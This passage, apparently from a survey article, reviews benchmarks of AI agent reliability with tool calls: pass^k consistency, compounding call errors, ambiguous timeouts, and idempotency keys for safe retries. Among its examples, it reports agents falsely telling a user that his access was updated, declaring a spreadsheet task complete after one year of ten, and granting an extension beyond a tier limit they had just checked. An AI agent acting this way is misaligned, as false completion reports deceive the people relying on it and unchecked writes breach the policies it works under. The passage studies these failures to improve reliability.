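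Zheng and colleagues then let the agents write short programs that called the same tools. Accuracy rose for all 11 models, and the average number of tool calls fell from 60 to 16 per task. Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose to 81.11% of attempts, and its pass^3 rose to 68.66%. A loop in a program applies the same steps to every row, whereas a model that makes each call itself can make a mistake on any of them. The benefit was larger for filtering and collecting data than for judgements about exact limits, such as whether a room is big enough for a meeting. Several of the published pass^3 percentages, including both of those for Claude Opus 4.8, do not equal a whole number of tasks out of 323, so some tasks or attempts may be missing from them.

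### Everyday requests

Many requests to a personal assistant end in a note, a reply or an edited file, which are harder to grade exactly than an office database. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) derived 100 such tasks for *ShellBench* from patterns in more than 10 million real requests. A typical task comes with about 190 files, some out of date or contradictory. A language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, grades 90 of the tasks against checklists, and code grades the other ten. An attempt passes only if it meets every item on the checklist.

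The study covers 19 models, five harnesses and three settings for how much the model thinks, with three attempts for each combination and 84,600 attempts in total. Agents passed 42.9% of the attempts. They passed at least one attempt in 59.9% of the groups of three, and all three in 26.5%. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average pass rate, at 62.5%. It passed at least one attempt in 75.1% of its groups and all three in 48.8%.

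If GPT-6 Astra had the same 62.5% chance on every task, it would pass all three attempts at a task 24% of the time. It actually does so twice as often, so its failures cluster on particular tasks or set-ups. Thinkingbox shows the same pattern for this model on a very different kind of work.

An agent can fail a ShellBench task even if it reaches the right conclusion and damages nothing. In one task, the agent has to choose a restaurant that suits a whole group. An old listing shows one restaurant as open, but according to an email, a private party has booked it for the evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts passed. Another 518 failed only because the agent did not name the files that supported its choice. The requirement is reasonable, since a user may want to check the decision, but Thinkingbox and E-Bench would not have failed an agent for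 leaving out the file names.

Of the 40,871 attempts that met every requirement for correct work, 11.2% failed a safety requirement, such as keeping private information out of a reply.

The grader adds some inconsistency. Koc and colleagues had people grade a sample of 290 decisions on single checklist items without seeing the model's verdicts. The human grades gave a clear answer for 278 of these, and the model's verdict matched it in 89.9% of cases. People confirmed 186 of the model's 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails. A task has eight items on average, and one mistaken fail on any of them is enough to fail a correct attempt. If the grader wrongly failed one correct attempt in ten, an agent that never made a mistake would have a pass^3 of 73%, because all three attempts must pass. Koc (2026) acknowledges in the benchmark's announcement, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world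 tasks*, that some of the variation may come from the grader, which judged each attempt once. The grader, GPT-6.1 Sol, is also one of the models tested, and it ranks third with 61.4%.

ShellBench is unusual in running the same models in several harnesses. In a typical harness, the best and worst of 18 models were 47.9 percentage points apart, while a typical model's scores differed by 8.3 points between its best and worst harness. Among the five highest-scoring models, however, the gap between models was 7.9 points and the gap between harnesses was 9.6, so someone choosing among leading models could gain about as much from the choice of harness as from the choice of model. Because these five were selected by their scores in the same experiment, the gap between them may look narrower than it would in a new one.

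### Whether reliability has kept up with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, Princeton University, 2026) tested whether newer models, which are more accurate, are also more consistent. The researchers ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task from two benchmarks. From *τ-bench*, they used only the 26 of 50 airline tasks that had no known errors. The other benchmark, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web browsing and work with files.

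Their measure of outcome consistency ignores whether the agent is right and considers only whether its attempts agree. If *p* is the share of successful attempts at a task, then

*C*_out = average of (2*p* − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The steady agent from the earlier example scores 1, and the erratic agent, with *p* = 0.7, scores 0.16. With only five attempts, the score is slightly too high on average. A task that an agent solves with probability 0.5 scores 0.2 on average instead of 0, because five attempts cannot split evenly and sometimes all have the same result.

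When consistency is measured separately from accuracy, an agent that almost always fails can score highly. On Thinkingbox, MiniMax-M2.5 failed all 20 attempts at 504 of the 507 tasks, so it would score at least 0.99 on this measure. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task. Some of the effect could also come from small models failing the same hard tasks every time. Pass^*k* does not have this problem, because a task that the agent always fails adds nothing to it.

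Rabanser and colleagues also compared how agents carried out repeated attempts at the same task. One measure compares how often the agent used each type of action, a second counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another, and a third covers variation in cost and time. Agents chose similar actions from one attempt to the next but often took them in a different order. For tasks that change state, differences in order may be harmless.

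Their overall reliability score averages three things:

- consistency, which combines outcomes, actions and resources
- robustness, meaning how much accuracy survives when they reword the request, rename fields or make tools fail
- predictability, meaning how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results

Over the 24 months, accuracy climbed steadily, but the overall reliability score improved only a little. Reliability barely improved on GAIA, which grades answers to questions, but it improved moderately on *τ-bench*, which grades the database, so the results are somewhat more encouraging for agents that change records. Most models also handled tool failures and renamed fields well from the start, which left little room for improvement on those measures. Outcome consistency, however, stayed low across all the models. The database evidence comes from 26 tasks and one harness, and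 the newest models in the study are several months older than GPT-6 Astra.

The attempts varied even though Rabanser and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Small rounding differences remain because a server groups requests differently depending on how busy it is. These differences can change a word early on, which can lead to a different tool call and then a different final state.

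### Why these scores do not form one ranking

Ranking all these percentages in one table would be misleading, because they depend on the benchmark as well as the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, succeeds in 43.26% of attempts on Thinkingbox, 34.47% on E-Bench and 21.1% on ShellBench.

| Benchmark | What decides success | Thinking setting | Attempts per task | Repeatability measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
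| Thinkingbox | code compares the final database with the expected one; 30 tasks also test the message | medium for most models | 20 | pass^20, plug-in except for Claude Opus 5 |
| E-Bench | code compares all changes with the expected ones | highest available | 3 | pass^3, unbiased |
| ShellBench | a language model applies a checklist to 90 tasks, code tests 10 | average of three settings | 3 per set-up | pass^3, unbiased |
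| Princeton's study | the benchmarks' own graders | varies by model | 5 | average of (2*p* − 1)² |

Pass^k usually falls as the number of attempts, k, rises, so scores with different values of k are not directly comparable. An agent with a 0.9 chance of success on every task has a pass^3 of 0.73 and a pass^20 of 0.12. Kimi-K3's pass^3 of 58.82% on E-Bench and pass^20 of 17.60% on Thinkingbox therefore do not show that it is three times as consistent with playlists and meetings as with refunds and insurance claims. Anyone with the number of successes on each Thinkingbox task could calculate a pass^3, but the two benchmarks would still differ in tasks, graders and settings.

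In ShellBench, 18 of the 19 models scored higher at their highest thinking setting than at their lowest. GPT-6.2 Astra rose from 50.5% to 66.4%, a larger gap than the one between first and sixth place in the Thinkingbox results.

An agent can also be reliable at one kind of work but not another. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Key Findings*, Princeton's summary of its study, says that reliability scores from a single benchmark can therefore be misleading. To find out how often an agent will handle refunds correctly, a company needs to run the agent many times on the company's own refund cases, in the harness it will use.

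## Why valid calls add up to a wrong state

A company's log of tool calls can't replace running the agent many times on graded cases, though reading it takes less work. The log records only whether each call succeeded, and even if only a few accepted calls have the wrong effect, many long tasks can end in the wrong state.

### The compounding calculation

Let *p*_acc be the chance that a tool accepts a call, and *p*_eff the chance that an accepted call has the right effect. A single call goes right with probability *p*_acc × *p*_eff. If a task takes *n* calls, all of them matter and errors are independent, then

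P(correct final state) = (*p*_acc × *p*_eff)^*n*

Suppose tools accept 99% of an agent's calls, and 99% of the accepted calls have the right effect. Each call then has about a 98% chance of going right, and a run of 20 calls has about a 67% chance of ending in the correct state. About a third of runs would therefore end in a wrong state, even though the log would record 99% of calls as successful.

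The log would show the same 99% for a much better or a much worse agent, because it depends only on *p*_acc.

| Call success in the log | *p*_eff | Correct after 5 calls | Correct after 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 99% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.10 |

### Where the assumptions fail

Real runs break all three assumptions behind the formula. Many calls do not affect the outcome, such as a second lookup of the same order. If only 5 of the 20 calls matter, the chance of a correct final state rises from 0.67 to 0.90.

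Agents also recover from some errors, because a rejected call returns an error and the agent can correct the call and try again. An agent that always did so would finish correctly 82% of the time, but only about 99% of the calls in its log would be accepted ones, because the log keeps the rejected calls. Accepted calls with the wrong effect are harder to recover from because the reply may not indicate a problem, although a read call after each write can catch some of them.

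Finally, errors share causes. For example, an agent that confuses two customers at the start will probably use the wrong customer in every later call. For a given accuracy per call, this clustering makes flawless runs more common. If 98.01% of calls are correct, the share of 20-call runs with no errors can range from 60%, when no run has more than one error, to 98%, when the errors all fall in the same few runs. GPT-6 Astra's failures on Thinkingbox cluster mostly on tasks it never solved.

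In Thinkingbox, tasks with more actions do not fail more often, although they should if each action carried an independent risk. The table gives the average number of actions per task and the average pass@1 of 14 models, both from Li and colleagues.

| Domain | Actions per task | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 4.4 | 58.81% |
| Car insurance | 4.7 | 33.18% |
| Consulting IT and HR | 5.8 | 36.21% |
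| Online bank IT | 6.7 | 37.41% |
| Hotel booking | 8.8 | 39.59% |

The retail result would imply a success rate of about 0.89 per action. At that rate, models should complete 57% of car insurance tasks and 35% of hotel tasks, but they complete 33% and 40%. The domains also differ in their rules and in how familiar models are with them, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of task length. Still, length isn't what makes car insurance hard.

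SafeActBench separates the work before an action from the action itself. In *From Evidence to Action*, Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran five models, each in two harnesses, on 656 cases from areas such as customer service, healthcare and smart homes. The benchmark is stricter than a check of the final state because a correct action still fails if the agent took it before looking up the facts that justified it.

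Claude Opus 5, running in Anthropic's harness Claude Code, passed 60.3% of tasks with one action, 60.6% of tasks with a chain of actions (2.4 on average) and 65.9% of tasks with branching workflows (3.8 on average). More actions did not mean more failures, because much of the risk came before the first action. When agents tried to act in single-action tasks, they did so before finishing the required lookups in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the model and harness. When they had finished the lookups, they passed in at least 93% of runs in nine of the ten model and harness combinations. These pass rates may be high partly because agents finish their lookups more often on easy cases.

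The figure of 0.67 is therefore not a forecast for a real 20-call task. Despite these objections, the calculation still shows that a log of accepted calls does not guarantee any minimum share of correct final states.

### Routes to a wrong state

An agent can change the wrong record, write the wrong value, leave out a write, make an extra one, act in the wrong order or stop too early. A single mistake can fit several of these categories. When the agent refunded Mara's Aster instead of her Corvo, it chose the wrong record, made an extra refund and left out the correct one.

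A model's attempt to be helpful can produce wrong records. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, read 900 runs by three older models and found that the models sometimes replaced a missing entity with a plausible alternative. Whether a tool catches such a mistake can depend on whether the substitute exists. In one of Lin and colleagues' cases, GPT-5.6 Sol had to submit the bibliography for a literature review. A lookup had returned `cites_filtered_v3`, but the model submitted `cset_filtered_61`, and the simulator did not carry out the submission. If a set with that name had existed, a tool that checked only for existence would have submitted the wrong bibliography.

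Several of the other routes appear in runs that Li and colleagues publish in full. One shows a wrong value. A customer complained about a $745 stand mixer that had been stuck with the carrier for 15 days past its delivery date. The agent opened a ticket and then closed it:

`zendesk_update_item(table=tickets, id=7, status=solved)` → success

The shop's rules required the status "hold" until the carrier resolved the problem. "Solved" is a valid status, so the tool accepted it.

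An agent can skip a required write and still satisfy the customer. In another case, a customer asked for an update on a ticket about a parcel that the carrier had marked as delivered but had never arrived. The agent found the order, the customer and the ticket, and reported that the ticket was open. The customer answered, "Thanks, that solves it." The rules required the agent to put the ticket on hold while the carrier investigated, but the agent made only read calls.

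The clearest extra write comes from car insurance, where a customer asked for more time to pay $210:

`billing_get_arrangement_history(policy_id=POL-3847291582)` → 2 arrangements in 12 months

`billing_grant_extension(policy_id=POL-3847291582, new_due_date=2025-10-15)` → success, now 3 arrangements

This customer's tier allowed at most two arrangements. The agent noted the two earlier ones in the ticket, then granted a third. The tool did not enforce the limit, so no call failed.

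Agents also make unjustified writes when a fact is missing. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 single-action cases, and three agents still acted in 47% to 54% of them. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent queried the relevant tool, though perhaps only after acting, so forgetting to look does not explain these writes.

Order matters when one write depends on another. In a Thinkingbox task, an employee named Daniel had read-only access to an admin panel and needed limited write access. The correct sequence was to revoke the old access, grant the new access, verify it and record the change in a ticket. The agent tried to grant the new access without first revoking the old access, and the tool returned an error. The agent then told Daniel that it had updated his access, but he still had no write access and there was no ticket.

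Agents often stop early on repetitive work. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks across 32 applications. One task required a spreadsheet about pop singles of the 1940s, with a sheet for each year. Grok-Code-Fast-1 finished 1940, said the user could repeat the steps for the other nine years, and declared the task complete after 66 turns. In another task, Claude 4 Sonnet had to collect the work of more than ten developers in a shared table but wrote only 91 of the 116 rows.

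Results by task length suggest that early stopping accounts for many of Toolathlon's failures. Models generally did worse on tasks that took more turns, but their results did not differ significantly between the middle third and the longest third, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 did better on the longest. Li, Zhao and colleagues suggest that models often quit before they have explored enough of the information available through the tools.

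An agent that stops partway can leave the records in a worse state than if it had never started. In Lin and colleagues' multi-action tasks, 10% to 33% of runs carried out at least one action but failed to complete the workflow correctly.

### A change number in place of a service name

In one of those partly finished runs, the decisive mistake was small. The agent had to turn on an approved form of diagnostic logging for a service called `admin-api`, leave authentication enabled, and create a task for someone to validate the change. GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's Codex harness, made 17 lookups and then two writes. R1 stands for the identifier that the first write returned.

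| Call | Reply |
|---|---|
| `config_apply(env="prod", key="diagnostic.request_logging", service="admin-api", value="enabled")` | applied; configuration revision R1 |
| `post_change_validation_task_create(config_revision_id="R1", reference_id="CHG-DIAG-013")` | rejected; action not executed |

The model copied the new revision identifier correctly from one call to the next, but it put the change request number in `reference_id`, which required the service name. Both values are short strings connected with the job, and the name `reference_id` could fit either. The model already had the right value, `admin-api`, and had used it correctly in the previous call.

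The rejection did not undo the first write, so logging stayed on in production with no task to validate it. The run ended there, so it is unknown whether the model would have corrected the argument on a second try. A more permissive tool might have accepted the change number, and the log would then have shown two successful writes and a validation task with the wrong reference.

### Thinkingbox's failure breakdown

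Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts of 14 models to find out how often different kinds of failure occur. They used code to examine the messages, calls and replies in each attempt and give it one label.

| Label | Average share of failures | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Tool usage | 79.9% | 62.5–97.0% |
| Wrong state update | 10.3% | 1.9–27.8% |
| Incomplete user resolution | 7.0% | 0.2–24.7% |
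| No state-changing action | 2.9% | 0.8–8.6% |

The 79.9% is for "tool usage" failures, a much broader group than invalid calls. It also includes failing to recover from an error, a failed precondition or an unsuccessful lookup, and carrying on as if an action had worked. Daniel's access request is in this group because the agent ignored an error.

Some attempts with this label may contain no rejected calls, since a lookup that finds nothing is still a successful call. In the missing-parcel case, the agent searched for tickets by the customer's email address and got an empty list because the system files tickets under numeric user IDs. The agent searched again with the ID and found the ticket. Another agent could have taken the empty list as proof that no ticket existed and opened a duplicate.

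Each attempt gets only one label, so the share with wrong writes is higher than 10.3%. The stand mixer attempt, for example, is labeled "incomplete user resolution" because the agent's final message was just "In the meantime?", even though the ticket also had the wrong status. Li and colleagues describe the labels as observable patterns rather than causes.

The percentages are also shares of failures, and models fail at very different rates. Wrong state updates make up 27.8% of failures for o3-pro, an older OpenAI model, and 2.0% for Claude Opus 5. As a share of all attempts, that is about 22% for o3-pro and 0.7% for Claude Opus 5. The strongest models rarely fail with a wrong write as the only visible problem. Nearly all their failures involve a tool problem they did not resolve.

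### Whether call errors predict failure

A breakdown of failed attempts cannot show that tool errors cause failure, because successful attempts may contain just as many errors. In one successful Thinkingbox attempt, a customer wanted to join the shop's membership scheme. GPT-5.4 looked up the customer's membership and got an error indicating that no active membership existed. This was useful information, and the agent then enrolled the customer correctly.

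Bechard and colleagues compared failed and successful runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 330 ServiceNow tasks, in which the agent wrote terminal commands that sent requests straight to the platform. Errors made up a similar share of calls in both groups, so the agent evidently recovered from most of them. One such agent, asked to order an iPad, first sent badly formatted data and used addresses that did not exist. It then wrote the data to a file, tried other addresses and completed the order.

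Failed and successful runs differed more in their number of calls than in their error rate. Failed runs more often ended after very few calls. Slightly more of them also went past 30 calls, which suggests the agent was stuck in a loop.

Toolathlon seems to show the opposite. For most models, runs with tool-call errors succeeded less often than runs without them, and the gap was widest for GPT-5. Across models, however, there was no significant link between how often a model caused execution errors and how often it succeeded. The best of these 2025 models completed 38.6% of attempts.

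All three results can be true at once because they measure different things. Thinkingbox's breakdown covers only failed attempts. The ServiceNow comparison uses errors per call, while Toolathlon compares runs with at least one error to runs with none. A long run has more chances to include an error, and long runs often come from hard tasks.

A made-up example shows how large this effect alone can be. An agent attempts 100 short tasks of 10 calls each and completes 80% of them. It also attempts 100 long tasks of 30 calls each and completes 40%. Each call has a 5% chance of an error, and errors do not affect whether a task is completed.

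| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Errors per call | 5% in successful runs, 5% in failed runs |
| Success rate | 54% for runs with an error, 69% for runs without |
| Failed runs that contain an error | 69% |

The top row of the example reproduces the ServiceNow pattern, and the middle row reproduces Toolathlon's. The bottom row resembles Thinkingbox's breakdown, although the errors in the example do no harm.

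Real errors do some harm. Thinkingbox's label applies only when the agent failed to recover, a condition the example leaves out. The interfaces also differ, since an agent with a terminal can rewrite a request in any form, while an agent with fixed tools has fewer ways around an obstacle. But when the Princeton researchers made tools fail on purpose, most models coped well. The studies suggest that errors do little harm when the agent corrects them but can ruin the task when it ignores them. A company would therefore learn more from its logs by looking for errors that no later call resolved than by counting all errors.

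### Why small models repeat a failed call

To recover from a rejected call, an agent has to do something different next, which small models often fail to do. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading models in these benchmarks.

After a failure, a harness usually adds the failed call and the error message to the model's context, so that the model can learn from them. Gumaan measured whether this works with a quantity called corrective gain:

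*G* = log π(*a* | *C*) − log π(*a* | *C* + failure record)

Here π(*a* | *C*) is the probability that the model writes call *a* in context *C*. If the record of the failure helps, the model becomes less likely to write the same call and *G* is positive. *G* was negative for all six models, both on simulated tool calls and on repairing short programs. When Gumaan compared four possible next calls, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. When the models always chose their most likely next word, they wrote the failed call exactly in 19% of cases after the failure and in none before it.

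After a call fails, small models become more likely to repeat it, mainly because its text is in the context and language models tend to copy text they have just seen. Gumaan tested whether the models repeat calls because they do not understand error messages, by replacing the error message with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. The models still became much more likely to repeat the call. The presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the effect, and the content of the error message made little difference.

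This explains which remedies work:

- Replacing the failed call with a description of the failure, written by the harness, removed 76% of the effect and ended exact repetition.
- Preventing the model from producing the same string again also targets the copying.
- Telling the model not to repeat the call did not help, and the failed call remained in the context for it to copy.
- Deleting the failed attempt made exact repetition 2.6 times as common, because the model was back in the context that had led to the failed call.

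The tendency to copy weakened as the models got larger, so it may be much weaker in the leading models, which is consistent with the recoveries in the ServiceNow runs. Still, Gumaan cites Yang (2026), who found that coding agents' error rate was about seven times as high when a failed attempt was still in the context. Treating their retries as independent overestimated pass@3 by 17.4 percentage points. Yang recommends clearing the context before a retry, although this backfired with the small models. It may help agents whose output varies between attempts, since a fresh start can then produce a different call.

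## When the reply to a call does not show what happened

If a call is rejected, the change did not happen, but if it times out, the service may have made the change without replying in time. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* separates the effect channel, through which a call changes the records, from the response channel, through which the agent learns about the change, and either can fail while the other works.

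### Lost, partial, delayed and wrong

Suppose an agent in an accounts department has to pay a supplier, Brandt Paper, €240. The payment service carries out every payment order that reaches it. The table gives timelines for four ways the agent can end up misinformed.

| Case | Start | A few seconds later | Half a minute later | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reply | Agent sends the payment | Service pays, then the connection breaks | Agent gets a timeout | Agent pays again |
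| Partial write | Agent sends payments to three suppliers in one batch | Service pays the first, then crashes | Agent gets a timeout | Agent repeats the batch and pays the first supplier twice |
| Delayed visibility | Agent sends the payment and the service pays | Agent lists recent payments and gets an empty list | The payment appears in the list | Agent pays again before it appears |
| Wrong value | Agent looks up the amount due | An outdated copy of the invoice gives €240, though the supplier has corrected it to €204 | Agent pays €240 and the call succeeds | Agent overpays by €36 |

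The payments company Square uses the example of a lost reply to explain why its service needs protection against repeated requests. A payment goes through, the connection fails before the confirmation arrives, and the shop tries again and charges the customer twice. In an agent's log, this would look like a recovery, with one failed call followed by a successful one. A company searching its logs for unresolved errors would miss the double charge.

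After a partial write, the agent has to find out which parts are missing instead of repeating everything or giving up. Sometimes the service reports success for the whole batch, so the agent doesn't even get an error. In one task in *Verified Tool Calls*, an invoice row can exist without all its required fields, so an agent that only checks that the row exists would not notice the missing fields.

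Changes normally take time to become visible in large cloud systems, which keep several copies of their records. AWS's *Eventual consistency in the Amazon EC2 API*, a guide to Amazon's rented virtual machines, warns that a lookup may return "not found" for a machine the customer has just created. The same error can appear after a command to terminate a machine, and the machine may still be running. Amazon recommends repeating the lookup after a couple of seconds, then at increasing intervals of up to a few minutes. Agents that work through a web browser face a similar delay. In *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026), a test page saved its data five seconds after a button click. In all three trials, the browser tool reported a normal click while the database was still empty.

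A wrong value in a well-formed reply is the hardest of the four to notice, because nothing in the exchange looks unusual. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a broken calculator and 300 short arithmetic problems. The models often copied the wrong answer and invented a justification for it. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. These models are old, and they could do the sums themselves, whereas no agent can work out what a supplier is owed by reasoning alone. ToolMaze, a 2026 benchmark, includes tools that return yesterday's prices. Vaughan (2026) reports that its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, dropped from completing 77% of tasks to 42% when tools were faulty, but the lower figure also covers outages and discontinued tools. Protecting against wrong values usually requires a second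 source, which a check outside the agent can consult.

### Two histories that look the same

*Callability Is Not Operability* generalises the lost reply into an argument about what reasoning can achieve. Let *h* be the history in which the payment went through, and *h*′ the history in which it never did. Write Γ(*h*) for what the agent can observe of *h* through its tools. Here it observes the same timeout in both:

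Γ(*h*) = Γ(*h*′)

Let *A*(*h*) be the set of next actions that are safe after *h*. If the payment went through, the agent must not send it again. If it did not, the agent must. The two sets then have no action in common:

*A*(*h*) ∩ *A*(*h*′) = ∅

When a payment call times out, the payment may have failed or gone through, and an agent that sees only the timeout cannot be sure of acting correctly in both cases. Thinking for longer does not help, because the agent has the same information in either case. Choosing at random does not help either. An agent that repeats the payment with probability *r* is right with probability *r* if the first attempt failed and 1 − *r* if it went through. These probabilities add up to 1, so in at least one case the agent is right no more than half the time.

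After a timeout, an agent can usually look for more evidence before it acts. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested how well this works using Limbo, a simulation of six services such as billing, email and software deployment that records every change in a ledger. The study covers nine models and 25,930 runs. When the simulator carried out a write but dropped the reply, the six strongest models nearly always checked whether the write had gone through before repeating it, and they made duplicates in 0.5% of runs. Two weaker models made duplicates in 18%. For this fault, the evidence was usually available, and whether a model found it depended on its reasoning.

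The instructions in Limbo ended with a request that every action happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six of the models, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a lookup could resolve, mostly because of the weaker models. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) suggests that agents often don't check what happened. On its 12 tasks that change state, agents reached the goal in 70 of 180 runs without ambiguous replies and in 81 of 360 runs designed to produce them. An ambiguous reply occurred in 310 of those 360 runs, and the agent successfully called a designated checking tool before repeating the operation in only 60 of the 310. This count would miss checks made with other tools.

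Reading, waiting and asking a person are normally safe whether or not the payment went through, so the premise that no action is safe in both histories is also a strict one. None of these actions pays Brandt Paper, though, so the argument applies in full to an agent that has to finish the job itself and has run out of evidence. One Limbo service offers no way to look up a write. There, the strongest agents asked a human operator in 87% of runs with a hidden or partial change and made duplicates in 13% of them, compared with 28% for unprotected writes that they could look up immediately. Agents trusted a lookup even when it could not yet show the change, while the simulated operator always knew what had happened.

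A good guess may also be enough in practice. Let *q* be the chance that a timeout hides a completed write, *D* the cost of a duplicate and *M* the cost of leaving the task undone. Repeating the call without checking is cheaper on average than giving up when

*qD* < (1 − *q*)*M*

Suppose the chance *q* that a timed-out payment went through is 0.2, a duplicate costs €50 to sort out, and a missed payment costs €20. The expected cost is €10 if the agent repeats the call and €16 if it doesn't, so it should repeat. One timeout in five would then lead to a second payment. A company might accept that rate of duplicates for reminder emails but not for supplier payments. Some software libraries automatically repeat failed requests before any error reaches the model. When Li added such retries to the harness, the share of runs in which every required change happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

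### Making the states distinguishable

Tools can resolve the ambiguity by letting the agent check whether the earlier call took effect. Suppose a payment request times out and the agent then calls `get_payment_status(reference="BP-240")`. The agent stops if the reply is "completed", sends the payment again if it is "failed and closed", and checks again later if it is "pending".

An ordinary list of payments gives weaker evidence. Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) point out in *RetryBench* that a "not found" result can mean the payment failed for good, is still in progress, or went through but is not yet visible. Paying again without further protection is safe only in the first case.

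Even careful agents often duplicate a request that has timed out but not yet taken effect. In one of Limbo's faults, the request times out and takes effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The six strongest models made duplicates in 56% of these runs, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok-4.7. Typically they checked for the result, found nothing and sent the request again. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending also made a duplicate. This almost always happened on services with delayed lookups, where the agents had waited for the documented delay but could not know when the first request would take effect.

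Li proves that repeated lookups cannot solve this in general. Suppose an agent is certain to finish the task within time *T* when the original request never runs, which means it must send a second request by then. If the original instead runs after a delay longer than *T* + *λ*, where *λ* is the time a change takes to become visible, every lookup up to time *T* gives the same result as if it had never run. The agent therefore still sends the second request. The original then runs too, and the supplier receives two payments.

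Waiting helps if the service guarantees a limit on how long a request can stay pending. With the fixed delay of 90 seconds, a harness that waited 120 seconds before checking got 99% of runs exactly right. With delays from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting up to an hour got 84% right, and the average run took 50 simulated minutes. Software that could detect pending requests got 99% right in under 20 minutes. A status query that reliably reports "pending" would give agents much of that advantage, but a list of completed payments would not.

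### Making one action safe in both

A service can also make it safe to repeat a request, so that the agent does not need to know whether the first one was carried out. Services usually do this with an idempotency key, a unique string that the caller sends with the original request and any repeat of it. The service carries out the operation at most once for each key.

Suppose the agent requests the €240 payment with the key `pay-7f3a`, gets a timeout, and repeats the request with the same key. If the first request went through, the service returns the earlier result without paying again. If the first request never arrived, the service pays now. If the first request is still on its way, one of the two requests pays and the other has no effect. The replies the agent gets may never show which of these happened.

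AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent* explains that a client can easily perform an action at most once, by sending one request, or at least once, by resending the request until it gets a confirmation. With an idempotency key, the client can keep resending and the action still takes effect only once. The table adapts Liu and colleagues' scoring and shows how many payments Brandt Paper ends up receiving.

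| Next action | First request failed for good | Still on its way | Paid but not yet visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send again with the original key | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Send again with a new key | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Do nothing more | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The row of ones depends on how the service handles keys. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) describes a design that stores the key in the same database transaction as the effect. If the transaction fails, the key's entry is removed too, and the retry can run. If a second request arrives while the first is being processed, it waits for the outcome. *Scoring Recovery-Time Agent Security* (2026) describes a weaker design, in which the service compares each new request only with the keys of completed ones. The original request passes this check but is still waiting when the retry arrives. The retry also passes, and the service pays the supplier. The service then processes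 the original without checking its key again, so the supplier receives a second payment, for a total of €480, even though both requests carried the same key.

Idempotency keys also expire. According to Stripe's API guide, *Idempotent requests*, version 1 may delete keys once they are at least 24 hours old, and then treats a request that reuses a deleted key as new. An agent that resumes an interrupted job two days later may therefore pay twice. While the key is still stored, version 1 returns the saved reply to a repeat with the same parameters, even if that reply was an internal server error, and rejects a repeat with different parameters. A model might respond to the repeated error by trying a new key, and so lose the protection against duplicate payments. Version 2 instead tries to finish an operation that failed partway.

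Most strong models use keys properly when a tool offers them. Li gave four models a version of Limbo in which every unprotected write accepted a key, and the models attached one in 98% of runs with a fault. Duplicates fell from 61% to 9% when requests landed late, and from 74% to 7% when the network delivered them twice. A double delivery produces an ordinary success reply and no error, so only a key on the original request can prevent the second effect. None of the 432 late-request retries that reused the original key created a duplicate. The remaining late-request duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key for the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1".

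The wording of a prompt can make a smaller model choose the wrong key. Liu and colleagues showed three OpenAI models the valid key for a timed-out request and an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt labeled the invalid key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". In the other 30, it used the invalid key 11 times and left the task unresolved 19 times. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra chose correctly every time. All three models ran with reasoning switched off, so the result may overstate how easily Luna goes wrong in ordinary use.

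A harness can attach the key itself instead of leaving the choice to the model. *Verified Tool Calls* computes the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the request's contents and a time window. However, if the department owes Brandt Paper two payments of €240 and the agent sends both within one window, they would get the same key and the service would skip the second.

Another protection is the version-guarded write, in which the service stores a version with each record and changes the record only if the caller names the current version. *Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP/1.1)* (Fielding and Reschke, 2014) defines the web's form of this guard, the If-Match header, which remains in the current standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022). If the version no longer matches, the server must not carry out the request. It either refuses or, when it can verify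 that the requested change has already been made, returns a success code. The standard gives a lost reply as one reason a caller might request a change that has already been made.

For the payment, suppose the service offers `pay_invoice(invoice="88", if_version=7)` and raises the version to 8 in the same step as it pays. If the first call went through, the repeat still names version 7, so the service doesn't pay again. If the first call is delayed, the repeat pays and raises the version, and the service refuses the original when it arrives. A refusal shows only that the invoice has changed. A colleague may have just corrected the address, leaving the bill unpaid, so the agent has to read the invoice again before continuing.

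The guard also prevents a mistake that a key would not. A colleague might correct the invoice from €240 to €204 after the agent has read it. A payment of €240 with a valid key would still succeed, but the guarded payment would fail because the version has changed.

### AFT-Bench

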